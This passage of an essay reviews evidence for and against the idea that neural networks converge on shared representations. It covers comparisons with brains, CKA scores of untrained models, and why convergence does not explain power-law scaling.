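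*The Information-Theoretic Imperative* (2025) replies to this objection by comparing networks with brains. It grants that both process similar images and solve similar tasks, but points out that brains evolve and grow under tight energy limits, which is very different from how engineers train a network. It argues that if such different processes lead to similar representations, some common constraint must be selecting them. This is a fair point, but the evidence on brains is disputed. *The Umwelt Representation Hypothesis* (2026) notes that networks with very different designs match recordings of brain activity about equally well, and argues that systematic differences between perceptual systems count against any strong form of universality.

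A shared design can make networks similar without any learning. *Convergence Without Understanding* (2026) compared language models before and after training. Untrained models, whose parameters were still random, had a CKA score of 0.864, while trained ones had 0.612, so training made the models less alike on this measure. Width inflates CKA scores, so the exact values may not mean much, but the result shows why every such study needs an untrained comparison. *Mathematical Principles and Experimental Discoveries of the Emergence of Symbolic Patterns* (2026) found that Qwen and DeepSeek models rely on many of the same combinations of input words, but the same caution applies because both are transformers trained on large collections of text.

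Researchers also copy one another and build for the same hardware. Huh and colleagues raised this themselves, noting that many developers want systems that reason like people and that designs succeed partly because they suit the available chips. If every lab adopts what worked for its rivals, networks will grow more alike even if many other designs would have worked.

*Representation biases* (2025) suggests that networks could be converging only on the simplest features of their inputs, which take up most of a representation whether or not they matter most to the result. It also allows for a more hopeful explanation, that only some solutions are efficient to compute or possible to reach by training. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) objects that even real agreement between networks wouldn't show that they agree about reality, since they could have learned the same accidental correlations.

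### The destination and the speed

If convergence is real, it could explain why so many designs work. When only a few representations work well across a varied set of tasks, any network that is flexible enough and sees enough data should end up near one of them. That would be consistent with the xLSTM matching the transformer's loss at the same size, even though it handles earlier text very differently. It would also explain why intelligent behaviour could evolve in both crows and apes, despite their different brains.

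Convergence can't explain why loss falls as a power law, because it concerns where networks end up, not how fast they get there. Two designs could approach the same best representation with very different exponents. Huh and colleagues accept that methods can scale with different efficiency. They take the power law from Hestness and colleagues rather than deriving it, and use it to argue that enough data should leave very few solutions.

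The agreement that researchers have measured is also mostly in the strongest patterns, so it does little to explain why larger networks keep improving. When Koepke and colleagues kept only the three strongest patterns in each representation, agreement between vision and language models was 0.75. With all the weaker patterns included, it fell to 0.55. In the theory of Maloney and colleagues, larger networks improve by capturing weaker and weaker patterns, so vision and language models agree best on the patterns a network would learn first.

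Language models might still agree with one another about the weak patterns. In the same experiments, six of them ranked similarities within a category of photographs almost identically, with agreement scores of 0.94 to 0.98. If models of different designs learn the same weak patterns in the same order, that would help explain why their curves have similar exponents. Researchers could test this by training several designs on the same text and recording the size at which each pattern first appears.
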